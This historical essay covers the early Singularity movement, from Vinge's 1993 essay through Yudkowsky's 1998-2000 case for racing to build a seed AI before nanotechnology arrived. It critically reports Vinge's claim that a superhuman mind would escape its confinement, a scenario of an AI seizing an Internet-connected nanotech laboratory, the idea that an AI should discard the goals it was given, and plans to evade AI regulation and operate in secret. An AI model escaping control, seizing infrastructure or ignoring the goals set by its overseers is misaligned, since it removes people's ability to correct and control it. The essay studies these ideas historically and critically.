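# Friendly AI and the race against nanotechnology in the early Singularity movement

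## The extropians, the Singularity and the fear of nanotechnology

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose goals lead it to benefit humans and not harm them, and which keeps those goals as it changes itself. The idea took shape around 2000 among the extropians, a transhumanist movement that began in California around 1990. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the biological limits of the body and mind. Many extropians expected someone to create a greater-than-human intelligence within a few decades, after which nobody could foresee events. They called this the Singularity. They also expected molecular nanotechnology, in which machines build products, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules exactly where the designer wants them. Some feared that a war fought with such machines could wipe out humanity before the Singularity came.

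This led to an argument, mostly by email, about whether to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible so that it could protect everyone. The same people came to see an AI with the wrong goals as an existential risk of its own, meaning a threat that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Their messages are easier to follow with some knowledge of a 1993 essay, a 1986 book and who was on which mailing list.

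### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He later republished it, with added notes, as *Technological Singularity* (2013). Vinge predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

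Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might come about. Engineers might build a computer that was awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge thought that working through networks and interfaces, which he called Intelligence Amplification, was very likely easier than pure AI, because it starts from a human mind that already works.

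The essay's central claim is about speed. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but humans can run what-if experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intelligence that ran such experiments faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and it could work on designing an even more intelligent successor. Vinge quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had made this point in the 1960s. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing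 consequence that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge considered that the Singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually believe, in which case the computers of the day fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Vinge thought the strongest objection was that people might get the hardware but never develop the software to organise it into anything superhuman.

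But if the Singularity could happen, he was sure it would. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also did not expect anyone to keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that an hour for them is more than a century for the prisoner, who would eventually find a way out. He was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, which competition would favour. He counted the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results. He thought human beings were still free to set the initial conditions, and much of the later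 quarrel was about who should set them and how long they had.

### Seed AI and hard takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky was seventeen when he reduced this reasoning to a few lines of arithmetic. *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996), an email to a man whose Fortune magazine interview the extropians had been discussing, starts from the rule of thumb that computers double in power every eighteen months. Yudkowsky reasoned that once computers match human researchers, these become eighteen *subjective* months, as experienced by researchers running on those same computers. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third four and a half, and so on. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … sums to 36 months, so computing power would become infinite three years after computers match humans.

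To estimate the date, he put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12. Closing that gap of 100,000 times takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years. Adding the three years gives a date close to his own estimate of about 2025.

Yudkowsky called the argument totally implausible in the same email. He wrote that it was too optimistic, because bacteria in a dish do not go on doubling until they outweigh the world, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. The first objection is a real problem for the argument, which reaches infinity only by assuming that thinking time alone limits the making of computers, as if factories and experiments took no time. It also leaves out software, the difficulty that had worried Vinge most.

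Seed AI, the version that mattered in the debate around 2000, relies on software from the start. In a 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky defined it as AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A seed AI begins below human level but can work on its own design. Each redesign makes it more intelligent, and therefore better at the next redesign. This loop can begin without faster chips. It may not continue, however, if each improvement leads to a smaller one, and nobody in 2000 had a working system on which to check.

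If the loop does keep going, its speed matters. In notes added to his essay around 2003, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. A soft takeoff would give people time to plan and to experiment as it happened, while in a hard takeoff they could rely only on what they had prepared beforehand. The worst case he could think of was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states, each with a secret project for superhuman power.

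### Nanotechnology, by accident and on purpose

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler called all technology so far, from chipped flint to silicon chips, bulk technology, because it handles atoms in huge numbers at once. He expected a molecular technology to replace it, one that would handle individual atoms and molecules with control and precision. He cited biology as evidence that this was possible. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by reading instructions from a strand of RNA. Some of those proteins serve as machines too, as in the reversible, variable-speed motor that bacteria use to swim.

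Nature already had programmable machinery on this scale, and Drexler proposed that engineers use it and then improve on it. They would design new proteins to serve as motors, bearings and moving parts, and build from these a robot arm small enough to handle single molecules. The obstacle in 1986 was that a protein's shape depends on how its chain folds, and biochemists could not predict how a long natural chain would fold. Drexler answered that engineers had an easier job than scientists, because they could choose chains that fold predictably instead of having to predict how natural ones fold. Biochemists had already done this with chains of a few dozen amino acids.

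In a foreword to *Engines of Creation*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky listed what nanotechnology might make possible: better spacecraft, devices that travel through the capillaries to repair cells, a cure for ageing, and intelligent machines made of trillions of microscopic processors. The foreword thus presented nanotechnology to readers as a possible route to AI.

The danger is that a machine able to build almost anything out of molecules could in principle build copies of itself, and if it could also run on whatever it found outdoors, nothing obvious would stop it from spreading. Drexler warned of tough artificial "bacteria" that would spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this grey goo. Robert Freitas, who quoted the warning in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, preferred "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. In *Kinematic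 Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle describe it as perhaps the earliest-recognised and best-known danger of molecular nanotechnology.

The people who wanted to race for AI feared deliberate misuse of nanotechnology more than grey goo. Grey goo would be an accident, and engineers can do a good deal to prevent it, for instance by never building a replicator that can feed itself in the wild. That precaution would not stop someone who wanted such a replicator as a weapon, or who wanted factories that copy themselves and then make weapons by the million. The extropians called a war of this kind nanowar. Vinge credited Drexler with pointing out another possible abuse: given what the technology could do, governments might decide that they no longer needed citizens. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought fears of self-replicating technology to a wide public with a magazine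 essay in the spring of 2000, but the extropians had held them for years.

### The lists and the people on them

Most of the discussion took place on the extropians' email list. In September 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and the physicist Freeman Dyson as well as regulars of the list. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that talk about the Singularity ranged too widely to test anything. Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge replied, and everyone who wanted to then debated the idea on the list for two weeks. The inner circle was much smaller than the group Hanson invited, and eight people wrote all of the 15 selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion (1998), including four by Hanson himself.

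In the spring of 1999, Yudkowsky started a narrower, restricted list for Singularitarians, people who work to bring about the Singularity rather than only predict it. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) named the extropians list as the new list's parent and said that members would pool their time, brains, influence and money.

Another mailing list, SL4, followed in February 2000. Its name stands for Shock Level Four, the highest of the "future shock levels" Yudkowsky used to rank ideas about the future by how startling they are. The Singularity belonged to this level. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky explained to the extropians in October 2000 that the scale was supposed to measure what a person can accept without shock, not what the person has heard of. He admitted that nearly everyone used it to describe what fascinated them. Newcomers could tell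 from the name that nobody would stop to argue about whether superhuman AI was possible. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list, with moderation and a preference for advanced topics. Relations with the older list stayed friendly enough that the Extropy Institute, the extropians' own organisation, lent its server for SL4's first live chat.

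People also met in person, at gatherings the Foresight Institute held in Palo Alto for its supporters, called Senior Associates. These brought together many of the people who feared nanotechnology and many who hoped to build it. Drexler was Foresight's chairman and nanotechnology was its subject, but Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate, and AI enthusiasts used the gatherings to present their ideas and as deadlines for their work. Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his technical document "Coding a Transhuman AI" for the May 2000 gathering, and a special interest group discussed the Singularity at one the following spring. The Foresight Institute's notice on *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* recommended the scale to readers but said the institute did not endorse any level as the correct one.

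These names come back throughout:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, wrote many of the documents over which the others argued. He never attended college, as his interviewer mentions in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.
- Nick Bostrom is a philosopher, later at Oxford, who worked out the concept of existential risk.
- Eugene Leitl was a regular on the extropians list.
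- Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer of an AI company called Webmind. He and Drexler both endorsed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.
- Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Ten years after his Singularity discussion he was still disputing the speed of a takeoff with Yudkowsky, in blog posts that became Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).
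- Bill Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin.
- Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met Yudkowsky on the extropians list and paid for much of what came next.

### The founding of the Singularity Institute

In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky asked the list who had founded the Extropy and Foresight Institutes, where their first money came from, how they incorporated, and what their charters contained. He added that readers could surely guess why he wanted to know, but should not take it as a promise. Four months later, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan that included an institute of his own and a target date of 2010.

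According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. A Wikipedia article preserved on a blog as *Yudkowsky* (2005) gives the date as 22 July and omits Sabine Atkins. The Institute was founded in Atlanta with money from the Atkinses. On its tax form, it gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It planned to build this AI itself, but later changed that aim. Public donations began only in April 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told the extropians that the Institute had become a charity and could accept cheques and PayPal.

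When these people discussed who should build a superintelligence first, their own side could barely staff such a project, and no government or large company took part. The Institute hired its second full-time employee in March 2004, and that year it considered a three-month appeal that raised $35,000 a success. Its first software project, a new programming language called Flare, began in July 2001. The staff abandoned it within a year or two, after deciding that inventing a language for AI only showed how little they understood the theory. The extropians' own organisation was hardly richer. Atkins (2000), in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!*, replied to a thread in which Yudkowsky had guessed that the Extropy Institute would spend a million dollars in total before the Singularity, and had said that even this was probably a huge overestimate.

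Their emails are the main evidence for what they thought, but the record is incomplete. The extropians list once admitted only paying members, who could not share posts with outsiders, and nobody archived its early posts. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared this loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria when he learned of it. Volunteers' mirror sites now hold posts from 1996 to 2003. Conversations at the Foresight gatherings mostly went unrecorded, and prolific posters may be more prominent in the archive than they were to people at the time.

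Yudkowsky, the most prolific of them, asks readers on his personal website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happens to have the same name. That includes his plan of 2000 and his first theory of Friendly AI. Both are still good evidence of what he believed when he wrote them, but not of what he believed later.

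## The case for racing to superintelligence before nanotechnology arrives

Between 1998 and 2000, Yudkowsky argued that molecular nanotechnology would probably wipe out humanity unless somebody built a superhuman AI first. He made the case in posts to the extropians list and then in a web document, which was about 400 kilobytes when he announced it on 1 January 2000. He argued that nobody could keep nanotechnology from arriving, and that without intervention it would end in a war that killed everyone. A superintelligence could prevent the war, but only if it existed before the weapons did, and he thought this left people too little time to be choosy about which kind they got.

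In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. He defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. He thought a war that killed billions but left survivors would probably count as at least a partial failure.

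### The future left alone

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody changed course. He thought powerful organisations would develop them as fast as possible, keep them from everyone else, and use them at once for blackmail or attack. People inside and outside these organisations would try to hack into their systems or seize power. The prospect of nanotechnology might even provoke a nuclear war before anyone had the weapons.

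Yudkowsky argued that forty years of Cold War without a nuclear war gave little reason for hope about nanoweapons, because they lack the built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely. In an August 1999 post, he wrote that once somebody had developed the basic unit, one person in a laboratory could have a complete arsenal within hours. He added that nothing would restrain a first strike, there would be no balance of power, and there would be too many players. Nuclear deterrence depends on a state being able to hit back after an attack, and it is easier to maintain when few states have the bomb. If weapons factories can copy themselves, a lead of a few days might let one side disarm all the others, so each side has a reason to strike early.

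The argument depends on how quickly the first working device leads to weapons. Yudkowsky expected almost everything Drexler had described to follow within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. Billy Brown, another member of the list, had already objected in late 1998 that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle. He thought design would take so much work that everyone would advance in small steps and no group would get far ahead. If he was right, rivals would have time to copy or counter what they saw. Nobody had built an assembler, so neither man had direct evidence. Yudkowsky admitted in the Plan that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, and that he could find no account of the stages of nanotechnology or how long each would last.

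Yudkowsky also changed his mind about the main danger. In January 1999, *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat as the most likely ways for humanity to die. He expected the outcome to be settled by 2025, at the earliest in 2005 and at the latest in 2040. A year later, in the Plan, he called nanowar far more likely and far more deadly than grey goo.

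### Why he did not try to stop nanotechnology

Yudkowsky said he could not even try to slow nanotechnology down, though that is the usual response to a dangerous technology. Brown quoted him as saying that slowing it down "just puts it in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's". Zyvex was an American company trying to build an assembler, and some of its people moved in the same circles as the extropians. Yudkowsky reasoned that only people who cared about the danger would respond to a plea for restraint, so restraint would give the lead to people who did not.

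He generalised this into a planning rule that one should assume at least one person in any large group will take the action one is worried about. Another of his rules, taken from a fellow list member's "law", was not to meddle in politics or social reform. The law was that the existing system was good enough to reach the Singularity, and that the upheaval from any radical change would probably delay it.

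Yet he did suggest precautions. In *Major Technologies* he recommended that Zyvex's researchers work in threes rather than pairs, and that everyone take the best available truth tests. Ideally, the equipment would be on the Moon, next to a nuclear weapon, though he thought this unlikely. When Yudkowsky predicted that researchers at Zyvex or the Foresight Institute would naively release the information, Brown replied that the Foresight people had thought a good deal about how to avoid grey goo.

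The Saddam Hussein argument works against one careful laboratory stopping on its own. It is much weaker against measures that slow everybody down, and Yudkowsky's own precautions at the leading laboratory might have gained a little time. But by August 1999 he was writing that he expected nanotechnology to blow up the world and would not make the slightest effort to stop it. A list member called den Otter replied that this made no sense unless nanotechnology was crucial to building the AI.

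### From a seed AI to a protector

An AI only as clever as a person could not stop a war, so Yudkowsky needed it to become far more powerful, and quickly. Max More, a founder of the extropian movement, accepted that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that it would jump immediately to something drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised and answered it in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the AI's computing hardware, and efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of that hardware. A seed AI raises its efficiency by improving its own code.

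How far an AI can improve itself depends on how large each gain is compared with the last. If each gain in intelligence lets the AI make another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the total grows without limit. He called the point where this growth begins the Transcend Point, and guessed that an AI would reach it when it understood its own architecture well enough to design new abilities for itself. Before that, it could only tune the abilities it had.

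Yudkowsky then strengthened More's objection by noting that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that there is a universal bottleneck at that level. He answered that human brains are wired by a genetically directed process at a much lower level, not by human intelligence, so the human plateau is weak evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. He expected an AI to get stuck somewhere below human level and then snap upwards past humans. The rise would stop only when the AI was intelligent enough to create what he called rapid infrastructure, which included nanotechnology.

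He acknowledged that this was a guess. He also allowed that with exactly the wrong balance between hardware and efficiency, the AI might stay at human level for years, ten at most, and a delay that long could have let nanotechnology arrive first.

In August 1999, Yudkowsky briefly described how the race would end. He said that with a planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code, and a Zyvex laboratory connected to the Internet with only human-grade security, the race would be over before anyone had time to panic. In other words, the AI would take control of nanotechnology before any army could.

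### Current Rate No Singularity

To estimate how much time there was, Yudkowsky gave each technology a "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) date, the year it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nobody made a special effort. He also assumed for each date that none of the other technologies had arrived yet. His date for uploading, for example, leaves out the help that nanotechnology would give to anyone trying to copy a brain.

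| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking mind and computer | 2020 |
| People neurologically modified as children start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading available to everyone | 2060 |

For nanotechnology he started from a 1995 magazine article in which Drexler had predicted it for 2015. After averaging in other experts' guesses and recent developments, he gave a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance of 2007 to 2015, and even odds of its arriving by 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the halfway point to 2010 or earlier. (Nobody had built an assembler by 2020, the end of his range.)

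At current rates, AI would arrive ten years too late, but Yudkowsky thought it would be easy to speed up. In September 1999 he estimated that transhuman AI and desktop quantum computers would both arrive in 2020. He wrote that AI differed because someone who wanted to accelerate it needed little more equipment than a desktop computer and a compiler. He therefore set a target of 2010 and said that 2005 would be better.

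His own curve shows why. It gives nanotechnology a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, which leaves 35 per cent outside those years, or about 17 per cent on each side if the curve is symmetrical. If the whole curve moves two years earlier, as he had moved its midpoint, nanotechnology has about a 17 per cent chance of arriving before 2005 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2010, so an AI finished in 2010 would be too late about half the time.

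Yudkowsky ruled out uploading because he thought it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to accelerate. Den Otter, who wanted to be uploaded, thought the gap resulted from how Yudkowsky had estimated it. Yudkowsky had taken his date of 2040 for uploading from a paper by Ralph Merkle on analysing the structure of the brain, and Merkle had considered only conventional technology. Den Otter argued that if assemblers arrived around 2015 and were as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed, uploading might be possible by 2020, about the same time as AI.

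He had a point about when uploading would arrive. But an upload that depends on nanotechnology can't arrive before it, and Yudkowsky wanted a mind that could be in place when the weapons appeared. Such uploading would help only people who had survived nanotechnology's first few years. Den Otter expected to survive them, and proposed moving to Mars or somewhere else off Earth and continuing the research there.

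### "Not being picky"

In March 1999, in the list thread "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". His most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, but he expected nanowar before 2015. His most optimistic date for his own project was 2006, while the earliest possible date for nanowar was 2003. Nanowar came first in both comparisons, so AI could arrive first only if it was early or the war was late. He estimated that a human being could become the first superintelligence in 2025 at the earliest, and more realistically in 2040. He said this was why he was not being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

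Den Otter would accept only a Singularity in which he personally became superintelligent, because any other superintelligent mind would have him completely at its mercy. He thought a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could be the first to become superintelligent. He also accused Yudkowsky of overestimating nanotechnology, which he considered fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and of underestimating Powers, the list's word for superintelligences.

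Yudkowsky replied the same day that he would rather risk a Power than goo, because a Power had a significant probability of being benevolent, while goo was certain to eat people. He argued that if Powers that started as AIs were hostile, those that started as humans would almost certainly be hostile too. In that case, he said, only the first human to become a Power would benefit, everyone would try to sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's chance of winning could not exceed one in a hundred.

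Another participant, Michael Lorrey, suggested choosing people of deep personal integrity for the upgrade. Yudkowsky answered that humans evolved integrity because they are fallible, have different goals and can hurt one another, and that a Power would probably not act on such feelings. In the late-1998 post that Brown quoted, Yudkowsky had asked Brown whether he really trusted humans more than AIs. Yudkowsky wrote that he might trust himself and two others, including the novelist Greg Egan, but would trust an AI over any of them.

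Yudkowsky concluded that den Otter should want an AI Power as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. This followed from his forecast. Let *q* be the chance that humanity survives if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and *p* the chance that it survives if somebody does. Anyone who cares only about survival should want to build one whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Yudkowsky thought *q* was practically zero, so almost any *p* would exceed it. In January 2000, den Otter wrote that, without hard data, people had to assume a 50 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction. Yudkowsky answered, "That's good enough for me!"

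The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the nanotechnology forecast. Someone who thinks humanity has a 60 per cent chance of surviving without superintelligence, and who accepts den Otter's 50 per cent chance with it, should refuse to build it. Yudkowsky did not think refusal could last. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list post from September 1998, he argued that some generation would eventually have to choose between Singularity and extinction, and asked why anyone should postpone the choice.

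The algebra also leaves out the choice between building a superintelligence quickly and building one carefully a few years later, because it only compares building one with never building one. On that choice, Yudkowsky wrote in October 1999 that going slow when one should have gone fast has much worse consequences than the opposite mistake. That is true if hurrying adds little risk, but if a hurried AI is more likely to be hostile, going too fast can also kill everyone.

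### Choosing between futures by arithmetic

Yudkowsky called his approach to these choices "navigation" and explained it in an appendix to the Plan. A navigator lists the possible futures, gives each a value, estimates how each available action changes their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest expected value. In his example, action A1 has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to Singularity, while the chances for action A2 are 20 per cent and 45 per cent.

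He assigned no values to the outcomes, and the choice between A1 and A2 depends on them. If Singularity is worth 1, nanowar −*d*, and every other future 0, then A1 is worth 0.50 − 0.30*d* and A2 is worth 0.45 − 0.20*d*. The two are equal when *d* is 0.5. A1 is better if *d* is smaller than that, and A2 is better if it is larger.

| How bad nanowar is (*d*) | Value of A1 | Value of A2 | Better action |
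|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | A1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | equal |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | A2 |
| 10 | −2.50 | −1.55 | A2 |

Yudkowsky said that he had never done such sums, because getting the relative quantities right to within an order of magnitude was enough for unambiguous advice. That precision isn't enough in his own example. If someone estimates *d* at 1 but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, and the two ends of that range give opposite advice. The probabilities matter just as much. If A1 had a 55 per cent chance of leading to Singularity instead of 50, the dividing line would move from 0.5 to 1. Yudkowsky's rule for such cases was that navigation is the wrong skill for a decision when the advice is weak or changes with small changes in the model.

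Rough numbers are enough when *d* is very large, and Yudkowsky's first rule, not to lose permanently, suggests that he thought it was. By this arithmetic, the better choice is then A2, which gives up some chance of a Singularity to make nanowar less likely. A successful slowdown of nanotechnology might be such an action. The method therefore doesn't by itself support racing. Yudkowsky ruled out a slowdown because of his separate claim that nobody could bring one about.

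Giving all other futures a value of zero also fits badly with his belief that almost none of them would last. Suppose that each of them eventually ends in Singularity or in nanowar, and that a share *x* ends in Singularity. These futures have a 20 per cent chance under A1 and a 35 per cent chance under A2, so the final chance of Singularity is 0.50 + 0.20*x* under A1 and 0.45 + 0.35*x* under A2. With only two possible endings, the better choice is the one with the higher chance of Singularity, so A2 is better whenever *x* is more than one third, however bad nanowar may be.

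Yudkowsky also applied navigation to disputes among his allies. Even if minds that began as humans would be nicer than minds that began as AIs, he argued, it would not follow that supporters of uploading should sabotage AI projects, because the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

### How he meant to win

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, so under the Plan an entire industry would work on it. Volunteers would first write a basic AI architecture called Aicore as open-source software. Programmers elsewhere would add modules for particular fields, such as cash-flow analysis. His main evidence that this could work was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt at an artificial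 mind.

The new industry would make money by selling tools that help programmers write and debug software. He chose this market partly because information technology made up half of all capital expenditure in the United States, so even a modest saving would be valuable. Cheaper development would also keep the software industry healthy, which would sustain demand for faster chips. His main reason was that an AI that understands programs is a step towards one that can rewrite its own code. When the tools were good enough, a dedicated project would build the seed AI, which he called Elisson, and run it on rented supercomputers.

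He estimated that about $100,000 would start the project and that $300,000 would pay two programmers for three years. The industry was supposed to multiply this. He knew that compressing so much progress into ten years could put enormous stress on the economy, so he wanted to speed up stabilising uses of AI, such as education, and avoid uses that would cause mass unemployment.

He hoped to do this without much public attention. The easiest path required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, and supercomputer vendors who would either believe in the project or ignore what it was doing when it ran the final program. He doubted that events would go so smoothly. He thought supporters should be ready to oppose regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed. He also wanted them to keep copies of everything in several offshore locations and be prepared to move to Australia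 or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI altogether, contributors could hide their identities with encryption and continue the project in secret. He had already given up a plan to run the final program on computers across the Internet, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

He did set limits on what supporters could tell the public. An introductory article could be vague about what superintelligences would do, but its author could not say anything he did not believe, and a reader who went on to the full story should not feel lied to. He called the ethics of leaving ordinary people out somewhat moot, because they would find out anyway. That answer addresses whether they would know about the project, but not whether they would have any say in it.

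After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a notice to the Plan that much of it was obsolete. A better understanding of seed AI had convinced him that a private team might manage with fewer resources, and the Institute did not plan to develop its AI as open source. He kept the idea of an industry as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder than he now thought.

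### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky was not confident of winning the race, so he prepared for losing it. He had set the target at 2010, but elsewhere in the Plan he wrote that the deadline looked more and more like 2005, which he called "not impossible" but "damned tenuous".

The first task was to keep the species alive. He proposed survival stations, most likely in space, that could support people indefinitely and grow into a society of reasonable size. They would have to be away from the fighting and exist before military nanotechnology did. He reasoned that if any intelligence survived in the Solar System, somebody would eventually write an AI. Nobody could build such stations with the technology of 2000, so supporters would design as much as possible in advance and launch soon after the first assemblers appeared. The timing would be difficult, because the stations would probably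 need nanotechnology but would have to be ready before anyone used it for war.

The fallback Yudkowsky rated highest was a brute-force seed AI. Nanotechnology should soon produce enormously powerful computers, and a program can make up for a lack of intelligence by searching through more possibilities. He pointed to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by examining, by his figures, two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. Programmers could design a seed AI for such hardware in advance and start it as soon as the hardware existed. He was not sure that brute force could reach human intelligence. A year earlier, in *Major Technologies*, he had predicted that an AI designed for unlimited computing power would need months of debugging, during which someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. Designing the AI in advance would help, but programmers could not fully debug it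 until they had the hardware.

If that failed, volunteers could try to enhance their own brains, most likely by attaching tiny devices to individual neurons, until someone was intelligent enough to write the AI or fix the situation. Yudkowsky recognized that devices that work safely inside a human body are much more advanced than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. The volunteers would have to rely on designs prepared in advance, trust whoever controlled the technology, or skip many safety precautions.

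Most of these schemes also required early access to nanotechnology, so he suggested making sure that the people at Zyvex knew who the Singularitarians were, and perhaps getting an endorsement from Drexler. He also considered how to prepare for nuclear war, which he thought would probably leave survivors, perhaps in Australia, and delay everything by ten to fifty years. Humanity would then face the same race again, and supporters could improve the odds the second time by storing what they knew about AI and computer hardware where it would survive.

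### Why he did not fear the AI

Once the design of a seed AI is published, somebody else may finish it. This did not trouble Yudkowsky much because, for most of this period, he believed that a superintelligence would work out the right goals for itself. He wrote in the Plan that anyone bright enough to build any part of Aicore without his help was bright enough to do their own navigation.

Yudkowsky was at first sure that superintelligences would treat humans well. In August 1999 he summed up the view in the old version of his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" as "The Singularity is absolute good" and "They'll be nice to us". By then he had a more cautious theory, which he called Externalism. He argued in January 1999 that morality exists outside human minds, and that the question of what one should do has a true answer, just as the question of a particle's mass does. He thought that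 nobody yet knew the answers and that they were probably as strange as quantum physics. If so, a mind much better than humans at finding out what is true should also be much better at finding out what is right. He said he was building superintelligences so that they could tell him the answers.

Yudkowsky explained the next day that an AI built this way can start with every goal set to zero. Such an AI would seem to have no reason to do anything, so he supplied one with an argument from decision theory. Either some choices really are better than others or none are. If none are, every choice has the same value, so that possibility doesn't affect the comparison between them. The AI can therefore act as if some choice is better and try to find out which. He called this an interim goal system because it would serve only until the AI discovered its real goals. In March 1999, Yudkowsky separated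 the design from the theory of objective morality, so that the AI assumed only that one option was "most correct".

On this view, giving the AI goals was a mistake. Replying to Bostrom in February 1999, Yudkowsky argued that choices follow from knowledge and reasoning, so they change as a mind becomes more intelligent, and that superintelligences would not pay much attention to their original goals. Billy Brown worried, in a remark that Yudkowsky and others were answering that September, that a "misguided band of Asimov-law enthusiasts" might build the first AI. In the same discussion, Brown said he was not worried about causing a feared scenario because the laws of physics would settle whether it happened. Yudkowsky explained that this meant the question had only one possible answer, like an arithmetic problem. If so, the builders could not affect the result and would lose nothing by hurrying.

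Even if all of this was right, everyone might still have died. Yudkowsky wrote in August 1999 that he did not care about his own survival or humanity's, because neither was among the minimal assumptions he needed to make choices. Under Externalism, if a superintelligence decided that people should die, that would count as a discovery. Den Otter did want to live, so Yudkowsky based his argument to him on the odds of survival instead.

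The argument has other gaps. A mind could know the truth about morality and not care, unless knowing it is enough to make a mind act on it. An AI could also assume that one option is most correct and still have no way to tell which. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky had given a moderate probability to a superintelligence concluding with certainty that all goals are worthless and therefore stopping. This did not worry him, since nothing would matter in that case, but people counting on the AI to prevent a nanowar would be left without protection.

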